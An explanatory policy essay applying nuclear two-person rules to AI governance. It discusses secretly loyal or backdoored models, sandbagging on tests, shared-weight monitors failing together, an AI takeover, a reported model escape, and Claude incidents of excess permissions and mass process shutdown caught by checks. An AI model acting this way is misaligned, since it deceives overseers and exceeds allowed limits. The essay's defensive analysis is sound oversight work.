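### Could an approver spot a hidden purpose?

Provenance records can show that only approved data went into a model, but not that the data was harmless. An insider could try to train a model to work normally for everyone but secretly serve one person, for example by hiding that person's misconduct or helping them take over the company. The training examples used to teach this loyalty might each look unremarkable.

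To detect this, an approver would need to know where each set of data came from, what behavior the rewards encourage, and why the researchers made each change. Reading a sample is not enough. If 250 of 10 million examples carry the hidden lesson, an approver who reads 1,000 at random has about a 2.5 percent chance of seeing even one, and may not recognize it. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing one, the approver would have to read about 120,000.

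A company would probably have to rely on an AI model to read all 10 million examples. But if an insider had already given that model the same secret loyalty, it might approve the data. The models that wrote and reviewed the examples could then fail for the same reason, like the crews at Minot who all trusted the same paperwork. Provenance records should therefore name every model that wrote, filtered or reviewed the training data, and at least one reviewer should be a model with a different history.

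Tests on the finished model might also reveal the loyalty, but it may appear only in situations the testers don't think to try. An insider who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them. The company could keep the people who design the tests apart from those who prepare the data, much as the military keeps people who know a weapon's weaknesses away from the weapon. If the loyalty is to the chief executive, neither group can safely report only to the chief executive.

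### Which runs should need approval?

Companies run too many experiments for a senior approver to review each one, and a government can review even fewer. The usual solution is to set a computation threshold. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration revoked in January 2025, used the same figure for its reporting rules. Neither the law nor the order required anyone's approval before training.

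If each of 40,000 chips performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, reaching the threshold takes:

10²⁶ ÷ (40,000 × 5 × 10¹⁴) = 5,000,000 seconds, or about 58 days.

This kind of threshold is attractive because the company knows approximately how much computation a run will take before it starts, and an auditor can check the amount from the number of chips and the time they ran. But the amount of computation has become a poor guide to how capable a model will be. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), adds that Anthropic later confirmed the figure includes reinforcement learning. Kaplan's statement doesn't cover every model,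 and a reply to the post suggests that Anthropic's strongest ones did exceed the threshold.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributes many recent gains to better algorithms. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports him saying that Anthropic had supported the threshold in SB 53 only as a starting point and had since June proposed lowering it to 10²⁵. The run in the example above would cross that lower threshold in under six days. Lowering the threshold would catch more models for now, but if algorithms keep improving, a dangerous model will eventually fall below it too.

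A government could instead use pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four, its loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. The same measure can be expressed as a perplexity of 4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree not to go below certain perplexity values until they can better understand and monitor their models. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that an employee of the evaluator METR thought perplexity was a much better measure than computation alone because it reflects gains in efficiency. Kaplan finds loss useful for forecasting a model's strength but points out that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning,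 which gives models much of their skill at science and code. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still make a model far more capable through reinforcement learning.

A developer could also manipulate loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) observes that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. A developer could presumably leave a model bad at predicting that letter, which would raise its loss while barely reducing its abilities.

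Tests for dangerous capabilities come closest to measuring what regulators care about. But a model has to exist before anyone can test it, so an approver deciding whether a run should start has to rely on a forecast and then check it against tests of the checkpoints. The tests can also mislead, since a model may recognize that it is being tested and deliberately do badly.

A different approach limits the share of a company's computing that goes into making models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that each company log and classify every job and disclose the totals, which an independent auditor would verify. In their example, a company cuts the share of its computing used for capabilities research from 64 percent to 19 percent. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly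 improves AI, by about a year.

The same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable, so much depends on how it is classified. In the full *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) acknowledge that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that tougher auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all computing, a company that reported 15 percent could be using 21. A cap also treats all runs alike, so a company could use its whole allowance on the most dangerous one.

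These triggers work best together. The amount of computation can determine which runs need a plan and an approver before they start, while capability tests and measures of loss can determine whether they may continue. The job logs needed for a cap would also reveal unapproved runs.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that US law bring the government into these decisions. It builds on *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that companies must slow down so that work on preventing risks can catch up.

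Under the November plan, companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model. The government could block its training or release if the risk to the public were unacceptable, but would have to follow a defined procedure. The law would also block models that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security.

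Amodei adds a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend it. The wait resembles a time lock on a bank vault, which stays shut however many people ask to open it. Nobody has to judge whether the model is dangerous, but someone must decide which models count as significantly more capable and which research counts as improving future models.

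Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, its staff may still use a new model for safety and security work during that time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would come between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability, so the waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

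Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a forecasting model to estimate that the 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day version by about two weeks. Both figures are medians from a very wide range, and for the first, Lifland assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. Lifland supports giving the government power to block training, but doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

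David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Large companies can afford audits and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can, and a regulator that depends on their expertise may come to share their views. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a related objection from the opposite direction, arguing that the industry shouldn't police itself and that Amodei's company was winning the race whose pace he wanted to set.

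Some details of the plan don't fit the charge well. It applies only to companies at or near the frontier, and the company with the strongest model loses the most by waiting. McCandlish expects the 10²⁵ threshold to cover more of Anthropic's models than of its competitors', because Anthropic thinks it trains more efficiently, although it can't see their figures. The plan would also leave liability in place. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei arguing that compliance with the new rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits, and that lawsuits alone aren't enough. The second claim is persuasive where the harm could exceed everything the company owns, since the company could never pay for it.

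The charge applies more strongly to how the rules are written. If the leading companies supply most of the technical advice, they may define "significantly greater capabilities" so that their next model doesn't qualify. The agency would need its own experts to prevent this.

### A central project with one board

Competition would matter less if the United States put the most advanced AI development into a single government project. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether it should, but describes how such a project could control its training runs. Congress would give a civilian-led board of technical experts binding authority. The board would vote at four kinds of checkpoint:

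1. before pretraining, when the plans are final;
2. after pretraining and before further training;
3. before anyone uses the model internally;
4. whenever the model is to receive access to more systems, data or computing power.

At each one, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that going ahead is safe. Approval would require a supermajority. If the team couldn't make the case, the project would stop, even if the only reason was that nobody yet knew how to make one. Hastings-Woodhouse expects this to happen and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary.

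Stopping a run would be much easier than going ahead with one. Any staff member who suspected an imminent danger could halt a run through one designated contact, who would have no dealings with the model because it might have learned to manipulate people. The president could also order a halt. Continuing the pause would require approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would make the final decision.

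A saboteur could abuse the power to halt a training run. If each of 1,000 employees halted the run for one hour a year, the project would lose 1,000 of its 8,760 hours, or about 11 percent. Hastings-Woodhouse considers having staff request a pause instead, but notes that this may be too slow if a model becomes dangerous within hours. Wasted time seems a smaller risk than a late response, because a false alarm costs money and anyone who raises them repeatedly can be identified.

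A central project also puts every frontier model in the country under one board, so a mistaken or captured board would affect all of them, whereas a careless approver at one of several companies endangers only that company's models. Foreign competition would remain and could push the board to accept weak safety cases.

### Delay, competition and readiness

The US military resisted locks on nuclear weapons because it feared being unable to fire when it had only minutes to act. An AI company rarely has to act that quickly. If approval for a training run arrives three days late, the run finishes three days later. A company can avoid some of this delay by reviewing the data for the next stage while the current one is running.

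A company that delays training risks losing its position. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and attributes the short 14-day wait to competition and pressure from investors. According to Parekh, Amodei notes that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is 13 weeks ahead and waits six weeks, its lead falls to seven weeks unless its competitor has to wait as well. A company that wants to slow down therefore has a good reason to ask for a law, though protecting its lead also gives critics a reason to suspect its motives.

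A US law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, who Amodei says are rarely more than six to twelve months behind. If a 75-day wait for each generation of models delayed progress by the full 75 days, four generations would add 300 days of delay, enough to use up most or all of that lead. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China.

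The benefit of a delay depends on what the company does during it. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continued in the meantime. But the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Competition could also reduce the approvals to a formality. The Strategic Air Command kept its enable panels but left the code where the crews could use it. A company in a hurry could similarly keep every approval step but assign the approvals to managers whose bonuses depend on the launch date. Auditors could check how often approvers refuse a run or send it back for changes. If a year passed without a refusal, they would have good reason to read some of the plans, though researchers may have submitted only sound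 ones.

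## Approving what insiders and AI agents do with a model

Once a company releases its model to staff, thousands of people may have permission to use it, and any of them could misuse it through that access alone. An engineer whose job is to find software vulnerabilities could use the model to find one and keep it secret for a private attack. An accountant could have the model plan a fraud that the company's auditors would miss. In both cases the login is valid, nobody steals the weights, and the request may look much like ordinary work.

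### How a few people could seize power

The extreme case of this kind of misuse is a coup. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could let a small group seize power without the cooperation that this has always required.

One risk is exclusive access, where a few people can use AI far stronger than anyone else's. As models become more dangerous, a company will probably let fewer employees use them without restrictions, but its leaders could demand an exemption for themselves. They could then put millions of copies to work on political strategy, weapons design or breaking into military computers.

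An AI with singular loyalty openly obeys one leader. Forethought imagines a company that replaces its senior engineers with an AI system trained to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want the system to have ethical limits too, but managers argue that limits would reduce productivity. The system later obeys an order to give the next model a hidden loyalty, because no law forbids it.

The third danger is that an insider could train a secret loyalty into a model. That model could pass the loyalty on to the models it helps build, including ones that an army later buys. These dangers reinforce one another. A leader with exclusive access to the best research model could use it to insert a loyalty that nobody else can detect, and a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly on tests to hide its capabilities.

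In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson put the chance of such a coup in the United States at about 10 percent, a number he called "very made up". He reasoned that a company leader might well stop short of anything so egregious, and that the plan might fail technically. If the plotter has a 40 percent chance of getting past each of these two obstacles, the chance of getting past both is 16 percent, and other things could still go wrong. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, since a president could also attempt a coup. His estimate reflects how worried he is and is not based on data.

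Forethought recommends that companies write rules against helping with coups into the documents that describe how their models should behave, and train the models to follow those rules. It also recommends that companies log how staff use the models and review the logs with each user's job in mind. Reviewers need this context because planning a coup can look like lobbying, and attacking a computer system starts with the same search for flaws as repairing it. Some misuse becomes visible only over many sessions. Finally, Forethought wants a team of testers to try to obtain a model without safeguards and to insert a secret loyalty into a model, under conditions as realistic as possible.

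Forethought also recommends sharing access more widely than ordinary security advice would allow, since that advice is to give as few people as possible access to anything dangerous. It considers access by a single person or group the worst arrangement for preventing a coup. It would share strategic planning abilities widely and give even the more dangerous ones to several parties who can watch one another, such as auditors and government safety institutes. A company that gave access only to its leaders would have little protection against them, although it would be well protected against a rogue engineer.

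### Objections to the scenario

Power may stay spread out without any special effort. *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, points out that AI might improve its own development only slowly, in which case no company would gain a large lead. Voters, courts and journalists also have strong reasons to resist a power grab if they can see it coming. The leading companies are only months apart, which supports this objection for now, but a few months would matter much more if progress became very fast.

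Efforts to prevent a power grab could also backfire. 80,000 Hours warns that publicity might give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, and that closer government oversight of AI companies could make it easier for officials to do so.

A commenter on Forethought's online summary of the report made the more radical objection that stopping coups might do more harm than good if rule by a small group would be a tenth as bad as an AI takeover and would prevent one. One reply was that coup plotters would have to trust their AI almost completely, because most of the humans who could check it would oppose the plot. That would make it very easy for a misaligned AI, one with goals of its own, to take power instead. The reply is convincing for a coup in progress, but less so for a group that already has secure control and time to be careful.

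None of these objections weakens the case for controlling what a company's staff can do with its models, because the risk of fraud and sabotage justifies those controls regardless of any forecast about superhuman AI.

### Too many requests to approve

The obvious way to apply the two-person rule would be to have a colleague approve each request before the model answers it. Assume that a company has 2,000 employees who each send a model 100 requests a day, that a review takes two minutes, and that a reviewer can do six hours of it a day. The company would then need:

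- 2,000 × 100 = 200,000 reviews a day;
- 200,000 × 2 minutes ≈ 6,667 hours of work;
- 6,667 ÷ 6 ≈ 1,111 reviewers.

More than half the staff would do nothing but review everyone else's questions. Even if a reviewer were always free, each employee would wait 200 minutes a day for reviews.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, make this much worse. If each employee also runs five agents that each take 400 actions a day, the company has another 4 million actions a day to approve. Even at 15 seconds per action, that would require about 2,800 more reviewers, more people than the company employs.

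A weapons plant avoids this problem because one job can occupy a team for hours. If the plant worked on ten weapons in a day, it would need ten people to act as the second person, and each could watch a job from beginning to end.

### What happens to people who check all day

Hospitals have long experience with frequent double checks, and many require a second nurse to check a drug before a patient receives it. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the research, cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses carried out more than 90 percent of the required checks, but only about 1 percent of the checks were fully independent. In most, the first nurse's words or actions influenced what the second expected to find, and these checks didn't significantly reduce errors.

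In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a researcher who observed children's wards called the second check of medicines "performative at best". The nurses were short of time, and many of the drugs were familiar. One said of a repeated dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today", and because that is usually true, the habit of cursory checking is hard to break.

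Software companies now face a similar problem, because programmers have to review large amounts of code that AI agents wrote. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' code in public projects during 2025. The reviewers approved 27.9 percent of the code in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects went down.

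This may be fatigue, but the agents also improved that year, and Yu and colleagues did not directly measure the code's quality. Approvals also need fewer comments than rejections. Reviewers who approve less than half of what they see are not yet rubber-stamping it.

Other evidence from software is mixed:

- At a company that told its programmers to double their output, the share of code changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026). The share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Some of the shift was probably deliberate, since the company had begun to let AI approve some changes. Humans were also no less likely to review AI-written changes than others.
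- *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public code for AI research. Humans typically reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than others, by about 8 percentage points, but the gap vanished when the analysis gave contributors equal weight instead of favoring the busiest projects.
- Humans went through 11.8 percent more rounds of discussion over AI-generated code than over human code in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), which suggests more scrutiny rather than less.
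- Studies even disagree about whether reviewers accept agents' code more or less often than people's, as *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software, and it used to ask the user's permission before many actions. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use it for a coding task, and replaced the command in one of the permission requests with a plainly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

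Anthropic sells the product and wanted to justify replacing the permission requests with the automated check. The testers also had less to lose than programmers working on their own code. But real users seem to find the requests tiresome too. They approve 97 percent of the requests, and 62 percent of users have switched them off or told the software to stop asking about a type of command. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness.

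In the same results, a tired human would have added little to the automated check. The check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that the software missed were apparently harder for people to recognize too.

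Users of Anthropic's Claude Code reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of its requests to take a single action. Many probably reject a plan because they want a different one rather than because they're worried about safety, but they must have read it to know that. A company is therefore likely to get more from human approval if it asks people to review a few decisions that deserve their attention instead of thousands that don't.

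### A short list of acts that need two people

An AI company could set tiers for model use as banks do for payments, but by type of act instead of amount.

| Type of use | Examples | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Writing code, summarizing documents | Log everything; software looks for suspicious patterns |
| Sensitive | Security testing, work with confidential data | Log everything; people review a sample afterward |
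| Listed | Removing safeguards, offensive cyber work | Two people approve beforehand |

Reviewing 1 percent of the 200,000 daily requests in the earlier example would take about 11 human reviewers. If staff performed 20 listed acts a day and the second person spent half an hour on each, that would add ten hours of work a day, which is less than two people's time. The company would need about 13 reviewers instead of 1,111.

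Sampling works best against someone who misuses a model repeatedly. If the company samples 1 percent of requests, an insider who makes 40 improper ones has a 33 percent chance of having at least one reviewed (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). If it samples 5 percent, the chance is 87 percent. The reviewer would still have to recognize the request as improper. Someone who needs only one answer will almost certainly escape the sample, so any act that could do serious harm in a single step belongs on the list.

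Four kinds of act are strong candidates.

**Removing safeguards.** Before the company gives researchers a model without safeguards for testing, the second person should know what the test is for, who will use the model and when the company will delete it. Forethought suggests going further and keeping no general-purpose version without safeguards. The company would instead fine-tune a model for each test and perhaps delete it afterward.

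**Very large allocations of computing power.** An employee who can run 100,000 copies of a model has a larger workforce than most companies do. The limit should apply to a person's total over a week or month, because otherwise the employee could avoid it by splitting one large job into many small ones.

**Offensive cyber work.** A newly found flaw in widely used software is dangerous until someone fixes it. Forethought suggests having several people oversee the search for such flaws, so that nobody is the only one who knows about an important flaw. It also suggests keeping this work away from executives and from staff who could insert a secret loyalty into a model.

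Two people would approve each person's or project's access to unreleased models once, for a limited time, instead of approving every request. Otherwise, researchers who use these models all day would again generate too many requests to review.

The logs would contain employees' private questions and the company's secrets, so the company would have to restrict who can read them. Forethought also notes that a court could order the company to hand over the logs as evidence. The company's lawyers might therefore prefer to keep fewer records, even though people investigating misuse would want more.

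### Who would write the list

The researchers who use the models know best how much each rule would hinder their work, but they also have the most reason to keep the list short. The security team is biased toward a longer one. Stix and colleagues recommend a written policy that sets levels of access according to need and possibly security clearance. The board they propose for internal deployment could approve such a list, and the team under it could enforce the list through technical monitoring and human review. Stix and colleagues drew on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs and toxins, which also limit who has access and what they may do.

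Some of the board's members should come from outside the company, so that the board is more than another layer of management. The board would have to review the list of acts that need a second approval for each new model, because a task that was harmless with an older model may be harmful with a newer one. Removing an act from the list should also require the board's consent. Otherwise, someone who wanted to avoid a second approval could have the requirement removed.

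As Stix and colleagues suggest, the company should also describe each internal model's abilities and safeguards to selected employees and government agencies before staff begin to use it.

A company's list does little to control a government customer. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that government contracts often forbid the company to keep any data, leaving it no logs to review. Forethought proposes that the government keep its own logs as official records, and that software report suspicious use to a body outside the agency, such as a court or a congressional committee. It also proposes that autonomous weapons obey certain orders only when several people authorize them.

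### When nobody is left to refuse

The two-person rule catches mistakes, and it also forces a person with bad intentions to get help from someone else, who may refuse. During South Korea's constitutional crisis in 2024, several military commanders refused orders, and Forethought thinks their refusals probably prevented something much worse.

AI agents now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, so a project that would once have needed 20 engineers may need only one engineer and some computing time. Any of the other 19 might have asked what the project was for or objected to it, and that check would be lost even though no rule had changed.

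Agents also make it unclear who is asking for permission and who is giving it. If an employee's agent sends a request and the employee approves it, the record contains two names but only one person made a decision. The same is true if a busy manager lets an agent handle approvals. A company could prevent this with a few rules:

1. An agent's request counts as a request by the person it works for.
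2. That person can't be one of the approvers.
3. Only people can approve a listed act, and each must confirm it in a way that an agent can't, such as by touching a physical security key.
4. An agent gets only the permissions that its task requires, even if its owner has more.

The last of these would have helped in an incident at Anthropic. Someone asked Claude to set up an account that could only read billing information, and Claude tried to assign it a role with full administrative control. Anthropic's automated check detected the mismatch and blocked the action. In another case, the check stopped Claude from shutting down processes across about 2,000 groups of programs, which would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of chips. Nobody had intended either action. An attentive colleague would catch such errors, but nobody could stay attentive while reviewing so many actions.

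### Can a copy of the model be the second person?

Letting one AI agent propose an action and another approve it is appealing because an AI can check every action in seconds and doesn't get bored. Companies already do this for routine work. Monitoring of agents is imperfect, but for millions of small actions the realistic alternative is a person who clicks "approve" without reading.

It is much less suitable for the acts on the list if both agents are copies of the same model. A copy can still help, because it hasn't taken part in the conversation that led to the request and may notice that the first agent misunderstood its instructions or that a document misled it. But both copies have the same weights, so any flaw from training is a common cause of failure. If training left the model unable to recognize a certain kind of danger, neither copy will recognize it, and a secret loyalty in one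 would also be in the other.

Models from different companies would be better at checking each other. In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggests that two companies train their models separately and have each model check the other for secret loyalties. In a military robot, one company's model could control the machine while the other's could shut it down. Someone who corrupted one model would still have to corrupt the other. The two would probably share some weaknesses, though, since AI companies train on much of the same text and use similar methods.

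A company may be unwilling to show its most sensitive work to a competitor's model. It could instead download an open model from another developer and run it on its own machines. The open model would be less capable and might miss something subtle, but an insider who had tampered with the company's own training would not have affected it. The company would also have to keep that insider away from the downloaded copy.

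Even a fully independent AI reviewer would replace only part of what a second person does. It could detect a wrong act, but a human approver can also be held responsible, resign, or tell a board or a court what happened. An executive also can't quickly retrain a human who objects, as they might an AI reviewer. A company should therefore require two humans to approve listed acts, with AI reviewers as an additional check.

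### What a refusal by the model could add

A model could also refuse to take part, as a soldier might. Forethought wants companies to train models to refuse to help anyone get around security or insert a secret loyalty, and to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. This training would apply to every request, including the great majority that no human will read, and it could cover senior executives as well as junior staff.

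The hard part is deciding what a model should refuse. Even "follow the law" is not a simple rule. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, pointed out that the United States began with an illegal act, and that its constitution provides for an army and a navy but doesn't mention an air force. Davidson agreed that AI trained to follow the law too rigidly might prevent desirable changes. He raised the possibility of having a model predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its judges were trying to be reasonable, but during a constitutional crisis people would disagree about what that ruling would be.

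A company doesn't have to settle these questions if people review the model's refusals instead of treating them as final. The model would stop, and two people outside the requester's team would decide whether the work could continue. If the model wrongly refused one in 10,000 of the 200,000 daily requests, they would have 20 such cases a day, which would take each of them a little over three hours at ten minutes per case. Much like a maintenance technician who halts work on a weapon, the model could delay the work but not overrule anyone.

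A model's refusal does little good if the person can switch to a model that will comply, much as other launch centers can carry out an order that one missile crew rejects. Anyone who can fine-tune the model can also remove the refusal, which is another reason to require two people to approve removing safeguards. The second approver makes it harder for one person to misuse the model by first training away its refusals. Neither the refusals nor the second approver offers protection if the same executive can dismiss the approver and order the retraining.

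## Who holds the final authority

Approvals inside an AI company do little to restrain a chief executive who can dismiss the approvers. The US nuclear system has a similar gap. Its two-person rules apply to technicians, guards and launch crews, but the president can decide to use a nuclear weapon without a second person's agreement.

### How the president came to decide alone

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons, a power known as sole authority. Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons*, a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, traces this power to the summer of 1945. General Leslie Groves, who ran the atomic bomb project, drafted the order to bomb Japanese cities. The secretary of war and the army's chief of staff approved it, and the documents suggest that President Truman had no part in issuing it. Truman took control of any further use that August,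 and Knight-Boyle thinks his earlier exclusion was a major reason.

Sole authority therefore began as a restraint on the military, which could no longer use the bomb without a civilian's consent. In 1948 the National Security Council made it policy that the president would decide whether to use it "when he considers such decision to be required". The policy, which the Department of Defense reaffirmed in 2024, rests mainly on tradition and on the president's constitutional role as commander in chief.

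Relying on one person also makes the "always" half of always/never harder to meet. After a gunman shot President Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with his authentication card still in a pocket. The FBI later found the card in a trash can.

### What officials can and can't refuse

If satellites detected missiles heading for the United States, military commanders would bring the president into an emergency conference. Advisers would explain the options, but the president could ignore their advice or decide without consulting them. By most estimates, the president would have less than ten minutes to decide.

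To give an order, the president reads a code from the card to a command center, usually the one at the Pentagon. The code confirms the president's identity but doesn't test whether the decision is wise or legal. The command center can send the order to the crews about a minute later, in a message of roughly 150 characters. Land-based missiles can launch as little as two minutes after the crews receive the order, and nobody can recall them after launch.

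Officers may refuse an illegal order. Under the law of armed conflict, a strike must be militarily necessary, distinguish between soldiers and civilians, and avoid civilian harm out of proportion to its military value. Robert Kehler, a retired general who led US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that a president launching a nuclear war without cause was "the most unlikely of the most unlikely scenarios". If no attack were under way, officials would have time to object, and lawyers would review any new plan.

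In *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control*, a 2021 law review article, Rudesill is less confident that the law or unwritten norms would stop a president determined to go ahead. Nobody outside the government knows exactly how the decision would unfold, and the present system has never had to carry out a real order. Kehler may be right about how his colleagues would behave, but the procedure gives none of them a formal vote.

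Refusals further down the chain of command are unlikely to stop a launch, because five crews control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles and only two of them have to vote for it. If each officer independently had a one in five chance of refusing, a two-officer crew would vote to launch 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and at least two of the five crews would do so 94 percent of the time.

### Proposals for a second consent

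Rudesill describes three situations a launch procedure must handle. An enemy may be attacking or about to attack, a president may order a strike without justification, or a president may order one too hastily, before anyone has examined its legality and the alternatives. The current system suits only the first. Reformers have proposed several ways to handle the other two.

**Certification by cabinet officers.** In a 2018 article, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman recommended that the secretary of defense and the attorney general confirm a launch order and its legality. This would add two people who know more than a launch crew does about the reasons for the order.

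In 2017 Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey introduced bills that would have barred the president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. Senator Elizabeth Warren's 2019 bill would have made it U.S. policy not to use nuclear weapons first.

Rudesill would allow nuclear use in response to an actual or imminent nuclear attack. In any other case, senior officials would first have to use the available time to compare nuclear and non-nuclear options, and could turn to nuclear weapons only if nothing else would suffice. Congress would have to put this process in a statute, because presidents can waive rules they set for themselves.

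The most obvious objection is speed, since a president with ten minutes may not be able to reach two cabinet officers. An exception for an enemy attack would deal with this, but someone would have to decide whether an attack was imminent. If the president alone decided, a reckless president could claim the exception.

Critics also fear that making nuclear use slower or less certain would weaken deterrence. This objection is strongest against the limits on first use, because the United States has long relied on the possibility of using nuclear weapons first to help protect its allies. It is weaker against a required process that does not apply to responses to a nuclear attack, and Rudesill maintains that such a law would not weaken deterrence at all.

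The constitutional objection is that Congress can't tell the commander in chief how to use a weapon. Rudesill replies that Congress already sets rules for covert action and foreign intelligence surveillance, which presidents once controlled almost entirely, and that Supreme Court decisions since 2001 have strengthened Congress's position. Nobody has tested this argument in court for nuclear weapons.

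Certification has a further weakness, because the president can dismiss both officers. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned rather than comply, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order that evening. The refusals delayed Nixon by only a few hours, but they caused a public outcry that helped end his presidency. The risk of such an outcry deters a president only if he or she expects to face consequences afterward.

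Rudesill concedes that no statute is certain to stop a determined president, but a statute would give the people who control the weapons firmer legal grounds for resisting.

### The same gap in a company

A chief executive can dismiss an approver, tell administrators to change the approval software, or move the work to a new team that the rule doesn't cover. Adding more approvers inside the company doesn't help much, since they all report to the same person.

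An outside key holder could restrain the chief executive under three conditions:

1. The chief executive can't dismiss or replace the holder.
2. The work can't lawfully or technically go ahead without the holder.
3. The holder gets information from people other than the chief executive.

The objections to requiring a second person's consent to a president's nuclear launch order are weaker for a company. A company rarely has to decide in ten minutes, and its chief executive has no constitutional claim to decide alone.

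It also matters what happens if the key holder does nothing. A training run that needs the holder's consent can't go ahead, but if the holder only has the power to halt a run, it continues, and a holder who doesn't know about the run can't stop it.

Lieu has sponsored a bill of each kind. His nuclear bill would have required Congress to consent beforehand. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that he and Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, after an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked a startup. The act would let a federal cybersecurity agency order AI companies to install a way to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. An opinion article in CyberScoop argued that the fix won't be so simple. Even a reliable switch would not stop misuse that nobody had noticed.

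The table compares five possible holders of an outside key.

| Holder | What it could block | What it would have to know | How it could abuse the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's board | Any decision by management | Plans and test results that management hasn't filtered | Put the share price first, or settle personal scores |
| Auditor | Only what a law or contract makes conditional on its approval | Job logs, access records and unpublished tests | Approve whatever a paying client wants, or leak secrets |
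| Government | Release, and training if the law allows | How dangerous the model is compared with others already available | Punish a critic, favor a competitor or keep the model for itself |
| Another company | Work on its chips, or anything that needs its share of a key | What each job is for | Delay a competitor or learn its methods |
| Court | Unlawful acts, once someone sues | Technical facts that the two sides dispute | Replace the law with a judge's own view of policy |

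### Boards and auditors

A board has the broadest formal power of the five because it can replace the chief executive, but using that power can be difficult. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. At Meta, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors who are supposed to oversee him.

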